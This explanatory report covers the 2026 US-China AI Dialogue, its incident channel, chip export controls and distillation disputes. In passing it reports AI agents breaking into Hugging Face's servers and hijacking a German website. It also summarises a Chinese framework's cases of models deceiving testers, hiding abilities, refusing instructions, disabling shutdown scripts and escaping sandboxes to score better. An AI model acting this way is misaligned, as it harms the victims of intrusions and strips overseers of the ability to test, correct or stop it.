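# The US-China AI safety dialogue: cyberattacks, model distillation and chip export restrictions

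## What was proposed and what the two governments have agreed

The AI Dialogue is a series of official talks between the United States and China on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence. The two governments announced it at the end of September 2026, as President Xi Jinping finished a state visit to Washington. They also announced an incident channel, through which either government would tell the other about a serious AI incident. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side, and Vice Premier He Lifeng leads the Chinese side. The two men had held a first session in New York on 20 September, and the governments promised another for November.

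American officials came to the talks worried about cyberattacks carried out by AI systems, Chinese companies copying American models, and the prospect of a Chinese laboratory building a model that is very good at breaking into computers. Chinese officials object that the United States asks for cooperation while limiting the computing power Chinese companies can get. Whether the talks can be useful despite this objection depends partly on what the two governments have agreed, which on paper is rather little.

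### Four terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic introduced in the spring of 2026, was behind much of that year's diplomacy. According to the Los Angeles Times, people across industry and government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to get into government databases, financial institutions and healthcare systems. A "Mythos-level model" is any model, from any country, whose cyber capabilities match those of Mythos Preview.

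Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. A company can own chips or rent time on chips in somebody else's data centre, which may be in a third country. So restricting who may buy chips does not by itself restrict who may use them.

The US chip export restrictions require a licence, which is often refused, to send advanced AI chips or chipmaking tools to China. In November 2026, the most advanced processor Chinese buyers could get under such a licence was Nvidia's H200, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

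Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer puts many questions to the stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which costs far less than building the same abilities from scratch. The two countries are in dispute over distillation without the owner's permission. In an April memo, the White House's science and technology office alleged that Chinese actors were running "industrial-scale campaigns" of this kind against American frontier models, though the Los Angeles Times noted that the memo did not accuse Beijing of approving them.

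### From Mythos to the September talks

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, started a dialogue with China about AI that included a difficult meeting in Geneva in 2024. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump administration to continue it, but that they "didn't seem particularly interested". In May 2026 he said that this had changed within a few weeks. Officials told the paper that alarm over Mythos in both Washington and Beijing had caused the change.

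Before President Donald Trump flew to Beijing in May 2026, American and Chinese officials quietly explored an emergency channel for AI. A senior administration official told reporters that the White House wanted something like the lines the two countries already have in other sensitive areas, but that its form and how formal it would be were undecided. On 19 May, after the summit, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). He gave no date or agenda and did not mention an emergency channel.

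By 21 July a date had begun to take shape. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) passed on a Reuters report that the talks would come before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. Reuters then published the proposed agenda on 4 September, in an article that ran as *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* in The Korea Times. It contained four American items:

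- The United States wanted the two countries to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. These are intrusions in which an AI system carries out most of the steps itself, whether on a person's orders or against its developer's wishes.
- American officials had floated the idea of asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and to share information that could prevent such attacks.
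- They wanted to raise the alleged distillation of proprietary American models by Chinese companies.
- They were worried about a future Chinese Mythos-level model.

Reuters attributed all four items on the list to one anonymous source and warned that the agenda and participants could still change. A Treasury spokesperson said that no meeting was planned. Events soon showed that the sources were right about the talks and Bessent's role, but there is less evidence about the agenda because neither government has published one.

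The list also reflects what the American side wanted to discuss. Reuters reported much less about what Chinese officials wanted to discuss, although its sources agreed that they were eager for the talks. Chinese officials had repeatedly stressed the importance of the talks in preparatory meetings and regarded them as a major result for the leaders' summit. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, told Reuters that the Chinese side doubted whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. Chips are not among the reported items, and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, has said that they were off the agenda.

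The proposal that laboratories police themselves fits what both governments were doing that same week, though it looks weak beside ordinary regulation. At a meeting of the G20 group of large economies, the United States urged the other members to avoid creating rules for AI, and China signed the resulting Carolina Principles, which discourage AI-specific regulation. After that, it would have been surprising for either government to propose joint rules in New York two weeks later.

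Bessent and He met there on Sunday 20 September. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the two sides had agreed to set up a formal dialogue with an "incident line" and would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. They would then start discussing protocols, so that both could agree on the leading dangers. Bessent named uncontrollable agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) and non-state actors, including those in cyberspace. This is close to the first item on the September agenda. Bessent did not list distillation as a danger.

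Bessent thus suggested that the two governments had not yet agreed on the main dangers. They would set up the incident line first, then work out what they wanted to be warned about.

### The texts of 25 and 26 September

The White House published its account of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China's Foreign Ministry published its own, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), on 26 September. Each account has three sentences on AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, taking the Chinese one from the State Council, China's cabinet.

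| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries have established it | The two sides agree on establishing it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
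| Incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

Apart from the name of the technology, the two versions match almost word for word. Governments often publish accounts of a summit that barely overlap, so the near-identical wording here suggests that officials negotiated the sentences together. Both accounts therefore support the promise of a dialogue, a date and a channel. The small difference over the date caused no practical trouble, because China's Commerce Ministry said two days later that the next session would take place before the end of November.

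The two governments agreed only to exchange views, which obliges neither of them to change a policy, test a model or restrain a company. None of the four items on the reported American agenda appears by name in the agreed sentences. Cyberattacks would presumably fall under "risks" and "incidents", and distillation perhaps under "risks", but a Chinese official who wanted to discuss chip restrictions instead could argue just as fairly that they harm the "benefits".

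Neither government defined an incident. In July, agents built on OpenAI models broke into the servers of the American company Hugging Face. The texts do not specify whether the developer's government would have to report a similar break-in at a foreign company, how soon, or how serious the damage would have to be. They also do not specify what the government receiving the report would have to do. Nearly two months later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not show who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

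The names differ because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he thinks makes intelligence sound "fake", and wants American documents to use "super intelligence" instead, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House plainly meant AI in general, but in the technical literature "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Under that much narrower definition, the American text would set up a channel for accidents with systems that may not yet exist.

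The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. Beijing replied politely but stopped short of confirming this. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quoted an unnamed Foreign Ministry spokesperson as saying that China "attaches importance to" the American position and "respects the US side's wording". Chinese officials still write "AI". The disagreement is harmless so long as both governments mean the same technology, but it shows that even where the White House reported an agreement, the Chinese government would confirm only part of it.

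### A dialogue inside the trade talks

Reuters had described the planned meeting as the first official talks devoted exclusively to AI since Trump returned to office. On 24 September He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry, said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of trade negotiations under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The round also dealt with tariff cuts, a trade council and an investment council.

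The ministry was more explicit in a 28 September statement, which appears in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry said that, as lead negotiators on economics and trade, He Lifeng and Bessent would establish the AI Dialogue, and that the consensus on AI was one of the outcomes of the trade round. It also confirmed that a first session had already taken place. Both governments' texts refer to the November talks as the "next" exchange, which implies that New York was the first. Some reports, including Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, nevertheless call the November talks inaugural.

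Other parts of the Chinese government described the dialogue differently. KBC's *China, US forge eight-point consensus after Xi-Trump talks* (2026) summarises the eight-point text as treating AI as a separate item alongside trade, Iran and counternarcotics. Yeni Şafak reported that Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry spoke of an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" on the same day as the Commerce Ministry's statement. He called it an important pathway for global AI governance and repeated Beijing's view that the United Nations should have the central role. These descriptions are compatible, since trade officials can run a dialogue that serves diplomatic ends, but the Commerce Ministry's version is the one that determines who takes part.

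There is a good case for the arrangement. Bessent and He Lifeng meet often, have their presidents' confidence and already have a working forum, so nobody had to build a new one in the few weeks before a summit. The drawback is that the AI Dialogue now shares a forum with the disputes most likely to upset it. He Lifeng has used his exchanges with Bessent to complain about American trade curbs, including in a July video call, according to Global Times. A trade negotiator whose job is to get such curbs lifted might find it harder than an official from China's science ministry to keep chips out of a conversation about rogue agents.

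The truce that caps tariffs between the two countries was due to end on 10 November, but Bessent said the governments had agreed to extend it by two months, according to Mint. If the wider trade negotiations broke down when the extension ended, the AI Dialogue would have to move to another forum or be postponed.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent spoke in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit. His prepared remarks, which Reuters covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), went further than the September texts. He expected the two sides to tell each other how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology. The channel would let each government alert the other directly to serious incidents, and the dialogue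 should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". EconoTimes added that either side should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its own models. On that reading, the governments would use the channel mainly to disclose their own accidents, and only secondarily, if at all, to accuse each other.

The exchange on testing was a new idea, and it would be more useful than a general conversation about risks. But it was an American expectation, which Bessent set out in a speech nine days before the leaders met, and the text the two governments agreed in September contains nothing like it. In the same speech, he told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

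Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. According to an account by the official news agency Xinhua, carried in Global Times (2026), Xi called on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination, guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account includes no remarks on AI by Trump.

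Bessent gave a more specific account to CNBC after the trip. He said the two presidents had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions", and that AI should not authorise major military operations on its own. TechRadar reported this as settled fact in its headline, but VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, pointed out that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement.

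The two accounts are compatible. "Human control" is broad enough to cover military decisions, and Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, so a wider understanding would build on that agreement. But Xinhua reported Xi saying what the two countries should do, and did not mention the armed forces, whereas Bessent reported that the two presidents had reached an agreement about war. Bessent's wording also leaves the scope uncertain, because having a human "involved" in "any" military decision could mean involving a person each time a drone selects a target, or only having an officer approve the operation beforehand, which would be much easier. TechRadar noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. For now, the reported agreement is best treated as Bessent's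 account of a conversation.

### The session due in November

It is unclear whether the Shenzhen summit counted as the second session of the AI Dialogue. In September Bessent had expected senior officials to meet on AI in that city, and in his speech he said the leaders' meeting would "advance" the dialogue, but Global Times described no separate session there. The Taiwanese news site UDN then reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue gets under way") that the two sides had confirmed a later session, on 27 November. It said that preparations were going ahead within the trade consultations and that officials had discussed the agenda and participants several times, online and in person. UDN named no source for the date. It also described the September promise imprecisely, as a session within the fourth quarter, when both governments had written November.

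News searches found no report that the session took place and no readout from either government. It may have been postponed, or officials may have met without disclosing it.

The silence is a little surprising, because the Commerce Ministry reports quickly on related meetings. American and Chinese officials held their first talks on agricultural trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, under the Board of Trade that the two presidents had created. The ministry issued a statement on 25 November calling the exchanges "candid, in-depth, and constructive", according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). It had used the same words for the whole September trade round, which included AI. Even a prompt readout of an AI session might have revealed little about its content, but it would have confirmed that the two governments had kept the date they set. The presidents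 were next due to meet in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

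## Washington's position: discuss incidents, leave chips out

American officials want to talk with China about AI accidents and attacks while continuing to restrict its access to chips. Trade Representative Greer said in September that export controls on chips were not on the agenda of the AI talks. His statement applied only to those talks, and Chinese negotiators still complain about the controls in the wider trade negotiations.

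### The case for separating the two subjects

The administration starts from the fact that an AI incident in one country can easily do damage in the other. Agents that escape their developer's control can attack any computer they can reach, in any country. In the spring of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times. The next target could be a Chinese bank or an American hospital. If the developer's government gave a prompt warning, the victim's government could disconnect machines and look for intruders. It would also know that the cause was a laboratory's mistake and not a foreign military attack, which is presumably part of what Bessent meant by preventing a "misunderstanding".

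A country short of chips needs incident warnings as much as a country with plenty, and sending them does not reduce the sender's lead. If the two governments had to settle the chip dispute first, they would probably never open a channel for these warnings, because two American administrations in a row have used chip restrictions to protect the lead of American companies. Bessent reasoned in the same way about military AI after the Shenzhen summit. He said in an interview that competition between the two countries would not affect their understanding that humans must take part in military decisions (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

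Bessent also argues that an American lead in AI benefits everyone, or at least the United States. In June he told the Economic Club of New York that China was willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead", as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In the November interview he called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using.

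The defensive argument is plausible. A model that is good at breaking into computers is also good at finding the flaws that let intruders in. If American laboratories have such a model first, defenders can repair the flaws before anyone can exploit them with a rival model. Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI created a clearinghouse for this work. *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, called the clearinghouse a notable step toward coordinated management of software vulnerabilities. An American lead could also protect Chinese users, who would benefit from some of the repairs because the two countries run much of the same software.

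Still, this is a better reason for Americans to want the lead than for Chinese officials to accept it, since those officials would have to trust American agencies to repair the flaws and not exploit them. Being ahead also doesn't prevent accidents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the German website ran on American models, and the leading country will usually have the most capable runaway agents. Beijing therefore has a reason to want the incident channel even with chips off the agenda, since at first it might receive more warnings than it had to send. But for the same reason, the channel depends heavily on how much Washington knows about what happens inside American laboratories.

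### The three requests

Washington asked first for a mechanism to notify the other side of incidents that reach the level of national security. Each government would report on its own country's models, according to the summary of Bessent's November speech in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The threshold would exclude routine incidents. A stolen customer database would probably not qualify, but agents loose in a power grid presumably would. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify because the victim was a private company but hundreds of agents took part. Each government would also decide whether its own incidents were serious enough to report, which is a problem when reporting them would be embarrassing.

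The proposal that laboratories "police themselves" would put much of the work on companies. A laboratory would watch its own agents for signs of an intrusion, stop them, and share what it learned so that other laboratories could recognise the same behaviour. This makes practical sense because a developer's engineers will often notice an incident before any ministry does. But a company may prefer to keep quiet about an accident that would frighten its customers, and under self-policing nobody can overrule it. Reuters did not report whether laboratories would share information directly across the border or through their governments. According to Reuters, Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, had been sounding out Chinese counterparts on the American proposals. Mundie co-chairs the Track II dialogue on AI, a series of unofficial talks between experts and former officials of the two countries.

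The third request, which Bessent made public in his November speech, was to share how each side tests advanced models before release. This looks like the easiest request for Beijing to grant, since neither side would have to hand over a model. Officials could compare how long they test, who does the testing and what result would lead them to delay a release. But under the June order, classified benchmarking helps decide which models count as "covered frontier models", the ones the government wants to see early, and by early September the government had not released the criteria for its reviews either. American officials could describe their procedures, but they could hardly share classified tests of how well a model attacks computers, the tests that matter most for a Mythos-level model.

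### What Washington can promise for its own laboratories

Trump signed the order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on 2 June. Developers may give the federal government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, so officials can look for national security risks. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) stressed that developers need not take part. The order states that it creates no licensing, permitting or approval requirement for new models, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* (2026).

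The administration had argued over the policy for months. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) recounts that some officials feared advanced models would make cyberattacks much faster, while others wanted to avoid safety reviews that might stifle innovation. Trump refused to sign an AI order on 21 May because he worried it could make the United States lose ground to China, according to an Associated Press report cited in THE Journal's *White House Issues New AI Security Framework* (2026). So rivalry with China had already influenced how much oversight Trump would accept at home, and leaving chips off a meeting's agenda would not easily remove that influence from US safety policy.

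The order only invites American laboratories to let the government test their next models for cyber capabilities, so Bessent cannot assure Chinese officials that every laboratory will do so. The invitation also does not oblige developers to report accidents after release. This weakens the request for notification more than the exchange on testing, because Washington can describe its testing methods even if some companies do not use them, but it cannot warn Beijing about an incident it has not heard of.

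Supporters of the order have some answers to this. Austin and Barsky (2026), two lawyers at Holland & Knight, describe the order as a notable shift for an administration that had previously favoured a nearly hands-off approach. They also point out that it directs agencies to strengthen federal cyber defences within 30 days and gives priority to prosecuting AI-enabled cyberattacks under existing criminal law. Prosecutors can demand records that a company would rather not volunteer, though usually only after the damage is done. Apart from setting up the incident channel, the two governments have so far agreed in writing only to exchange views, which they can do without compelling anyone.

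When Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times. A month earlier he had described the United States as ahead of China "by a lot", in remarks that The Morung Express carried in *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026). A required month of testing would be unlikely to erase the lead if it is as large as he says. If the lead is so small that a month matters, it is a much weaker defence against Chinese models than Bessent suggests.

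Trump's statements on international rules are ambiguous. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, according to China's Foreign Ministry, he also called for cooperation on "super intelligence". Trump has also said that he and Xi both want moderate rules. He may mean that he objects to rules from international bodies but would accept a few modest ones that he and Xi had chosen. That position would be coherent and would suit a bilateral dialogue. But the September texts contain no rules, so Chinese negotiators have little basis for judging what "moderate" would involve.

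### Bessent's two jobs

In June Bessent called himself one of the "point people" on American AI policy and "the point person" on the economic relationship with China. He now leads the AI Dialogue, and his department, the Treasury, is central to carrying out the June order. He also appears to have played a large part in the remote-access rule of 16 November. The Commerce Department issued the rule but described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took this unusual description as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

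According to Commerce, Bessent's department directed the newest restriction on Chinese companies' compute, even as he asks Beijing to cooperate on AI incidents. That role should give him advance notice of chip measures, so negotiators are less likely to be caught off guard. It also makes it hard for Americans who distrust negotiations with China to accuse him of softness. The administration can also play down the rule as routine. Its text describes it as "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and Commerce said the aim was to stop companies getting round existing restrictions through third countries.

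But Bessent's view of economic power makes it hard to treat chips as a separate matter. In his June speech he grouped semiconductors with AI as sources of national power in which the United States must lead, according to Fox Business' *Bessent lays out 5 principles guiding Trump admin's approach to economic statecraft*. That month he also ranked the danger of China getting ahead above concerns about safety or jobs. Someone with these views can sincerely want a warning line, because a runaway agent would hurt America too, but he will not readily give up a chip restriction to get one. The separation is best understood as a rule about what the two sides discuss in one set of meetings, since the two subjects are closely connected in American policy as a whole.

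Bessent also suggests that the restrictions matter less to China than Beijing claims. He said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy because they were trying to build their own, though he thought they were "probably many years behind" in doing so. But the H200 is Nvidia's second-tier chip, and few orders for it are weak evidence of how many of the best chips Chinese companies would buy if they could.

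### Disagreement over how hard to press Beijing

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, has reportedly been more cautious than Bessent about tightening the restrictions. The dispute became public over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that officials suspected of diverting advanced chips to China. Megaspeed denies this. On 13 November Bessent said on CNBC that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and Greer's office had for months favoured putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, which restricts foreign companies' access to American technology. "Commerce has the pen," he said. Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) called this an unusually public rebuke.

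Two days earlier, Curi and Caputo (2026) had reported in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* that the two men clashed over the company in a White House meeting. Their account relies on unnamed sources, whereas Bessent's television remarks are on the record. The Commerce Department denied that the conversation took place.

Sources told Curi and Caputo that Lutnick had resisted action against Megaspeed because he feared escalating the trade war. He also argued that keeping China reliant on American AI technology could serve American interests, according to a Washington Post report cited in Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*. Bessent would protect America's lead by withholding compute, while on Lutnick's reasoning America gains leverage by selling some.

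The dispute also undermines the claim that chips are a separate matter. Curi and Caputo found from the Federal Register that Commerce had added no company to the Entity List in more than a year. They linked the wider slowdown in enforcement to a wish to avoid antagonising China. If they are right, the administration was already adjusting its chip policy to suit its relations with Beijing while Greer kept chips off the AI agenda. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that the restrictions were open to bargaining outside the AI talks.

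Trump confirmed part of this. He told reporters that Lutnick "might have delayed" the listing because acting sooner could have caused a "blow-up with China". He said that one of the two men wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted a blow-up, but did not say which was which. His explanation of the delay implies that Lutnick was the friendly one, which would make the leader of the AI Dialogue the more confrontational of the two. Trump also told reporters that he understood both sides very well. Bessent later played down the differences, saying on 20 November that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions".

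## Beijing's position: chip restrictions undercut cooperation

Beijing questions what cooperation on AI means when one party restricts the other's access to compute. The objection has force even if the restrictions are justified. American officials want China to share warnings about dangerous models, and perhaps to restrain its laboratories, while they work to keep those laboratories behind. A Chinese official could fairly ask why China should help manage risks that American companies create with chips that Washington won't let China buy.

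### Who has made the argument

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, gave the plainest version of the argument that chip restrictions undercut cooperation. He was responding to an essay published on 12 September by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei called for "pacing", or slowing the development of frontier models when their abilities outrun the safeguards. He wrote that pacing worldwide would require cooperation with China, but he also urged the US government to keep its restrictions on chips and chipmaking tools. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, Xiang called this contradictory, saying that Amodei wanted China's help but also wanted to restrict its chips, computing power and models to widen the American lead.

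The state-run Global Times had already published a harsher commentary. Its writers accused Amodei of wanting to choke off China's supplies first and negotiate a joint slowdown afterwards, according to HK01's *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展 環時：美國「科技右翼」端出冷戰劇本*. They called it a delusion to talk about global AI safety while containing China. The complaint is older than Amodei's essay. In January 2025, Macau Daily Times carried an editorial from the state-run China Daily, whose editors objected that the Biden administration had announced sweeping chip restrictions a week before leaving office, after participants in a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing had agreed to deepen cooperation on AI.

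Chinese officials have been more guarded. When a reporter asked about Amodei's essay on 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Guo's quoted remarks do not mention chips. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that Guo was responding to Amodei's framing and took no position on any way of pacing. That same weekend, a top Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hinder innovation elsewhere.

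The closest official wording on compute is in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a technical document from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. TC260 drafted it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In a clause on supply chains, the committee lists export controls as a safety risk. It writes that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to create barriers to development and "maliciously" block the global AI supply chain, which endangers supplies of chips, software, tools and services. The committee does not, however, argue that the restrictions rule out cooperation on safety.

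Stan (2026), in *What the US-China AI talks are really about*, cites a Nikkei report that Beijing wanted to use the September summit to reopen the issue of chip restrictions. Nikkei's anonymous sources were describing the leaders' meeting, not the AI Dialogue. The idea of explicitly trading looser restrictions for a safety pact comes from Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, rather than from Beijing. He called the restrictions "an act of aggression" and, according to Domino Theory, thinks Washington should consider such a trade.

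People who raise the compute question may be making any of these claims:

- The restrictions show hostile intent, so American safety proposals are probably a trap.
- Limits on frontier models must bind American and Chinese models equally.
- A country short of compute has less to spend on safety work and less reason to accept limits.

Washington could accept equal limits without selling China more chips, but doing so would not end China's shortage of compute. It therefore matters whether a Chinese negotiator is asking for equal limits or for more compute.

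### Hostile intent

Chinese critics who say Washington wants to hold China back can take much of their evidence from American texts. Amodei wrote that his measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. Amodei is a company executive, but the Trump administration made a similar case in its AI Action Plan. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, the plan describes "denying our foreign adversaries access" to advanced compute as a matter of geostrategic competition and national security.

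State media writers infer that the safety proposals have the same purpose. On 30 August, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published a post about the talks. According to Perfil's *China fija condiciones para negociar sobre IA con EE.UU*, the post argued that the "control" Washington proposes would make China accept an order that American companies had partly defined. For example, if both governments adopted a definition of a dangerous model that Anthropic had written, Chinese laboratories might have to hold back models mainly because they competed well with Anthropic's.

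But a country can want to lead and also want fewer accidents. To show that the safety proposals are a trap, Beijing would need evidence about the proposals themselves, such as a limit whose burden fell almost entirely on Chinese laboratories, or American officials using incident reports to choose the next Chinese company to restrict. The incident channel gives Beijing little reason for suspicion, because Washington would have to report accidents with its own models too. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing gives it more. A full account of how Chinese laboratories test their models would help American agencies judge how capable those models are, though Chinese agencies would learn the same about American models.

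Xiao Qian, an AI governance scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested to Global Times that Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-weight models, which compete with it on cost and performance. Commercial interest may well be part of his thinking, but it explains American policy as a whole less well, since the restrictions also reduce American chipmakers' sales.

Defenders of the restrictions reply that the controls are a response to a military threat. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that looser controls would help Beijing stay militarily and economically competitive while it builds up its own chip industry. Amodei adds that a large lead would give American laboratories the "breathing room" to slow down. On that argument, the restrictions serve safety because no American company would dare to pause without them.

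Nobody has said how large America's lead must be. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be enough and getting no clear answer. She concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". If so, Chinese officials have no reason to expect the restrictions ever to end, and the promise that America will slow down once it is safely ahead is worth little to them.

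Still, Beijing's own conduct suggests that a government can restrict exports and negotiate in good faith. China requires licences to export rare earths and other critical minerals, which Asia Society describes as retaliation that has turned export controls into a two-way contest, yet Beijing has kept negotiating with Washington. American policy has also been less consistent than a containment plan would require. The Trump administration approved sales of the H200 to ten Chinese companies, and scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai saw "ambivalence" in its mixed messages on chips around the May summit. The evidence supports the view that Washington wants to slow Chinese AI, but it does not show that Washington invented its safety proposals for that purpose.

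### China's own rules for advanced models

Beijing can claim to take the same dangers seriously at home. Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as a powerful technology that the state can govern through technical standards, security assessments and outside testing, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. They were already planning for a loss of control in 2024, when the first edition of the framework said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control".

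On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes (isolated test environments), get round safety boundaries and attack real systems. The regulator used the phrase "extreme AI loss of control risks", according to The Korea Times.

TC260 released Framework 3.0 two weeks later. In the preface, the committee says that models have begun to improve themselves and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of the technology will escape their control. It also describes models that deceive testers, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions. One box lists reported cases, including models that disabled shutdown scripts and models that escaped isolation and broke into real outside systems to get better test scores.

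The committee also warns that an agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack a computer system, which could cause a large cyber incident without warning. American officials describe this central danger in almost the same way, as AI-directed cyberattacks that no person ordered.

They define "safety" differently, though. TC260 puts the clause on export controls in the same chapter as faulty chips and unreliable models. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, the principles of trustworthy AI in its appendix include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. A Chinese negotiator could therefore raise chip restrictions as an AI risk and cite a published safety document in support.

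The legal force of these measures varies a good deal:

| Measure | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for Generative AI Services | Binding since August 2023 | Services offered to the public in mainland China. Some need a security assessment and registration before launch, and regulators may inspect training data and algorithms |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Official policy of three agencies | Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents |
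| National standard on agent safety | Mandatory once adopted, still in draft | The safety of AI agents |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Risks and countermeasures for AI in general, with a detailed appendix on agents |

The framework may have more influence than the word "guidance" suggests. In an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, described it as a yardstick that regulators can use when they supervise a company. A company that ignores the framework breaks no law, but regulators may hold this against it at its next inspection.

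Zhao, the technology analyst, identifies two larger gaps. First, the framework gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to observe a model during training. Second, the binding rules apply to companies that provide a service to the public, which may exclude those that only release open-weight models. The law might therefore miss some of the models that are hardest to withdraw. China may close the second gap, since Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that the country was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to a Reuters article in The Straits Times.

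### Equal limits

The demand for equal limits comes mainly from the Yuyuantantian post. It said that the United States must show that its AI companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before "substantive" talks could take place, and that all participants should together draw the line between real security threats and mere technological competition. China Daily's editors made a related complaint about Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supporting Amodei's proposal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, they compared the three companies to a club that had drafted its rules before announcing the guest list.

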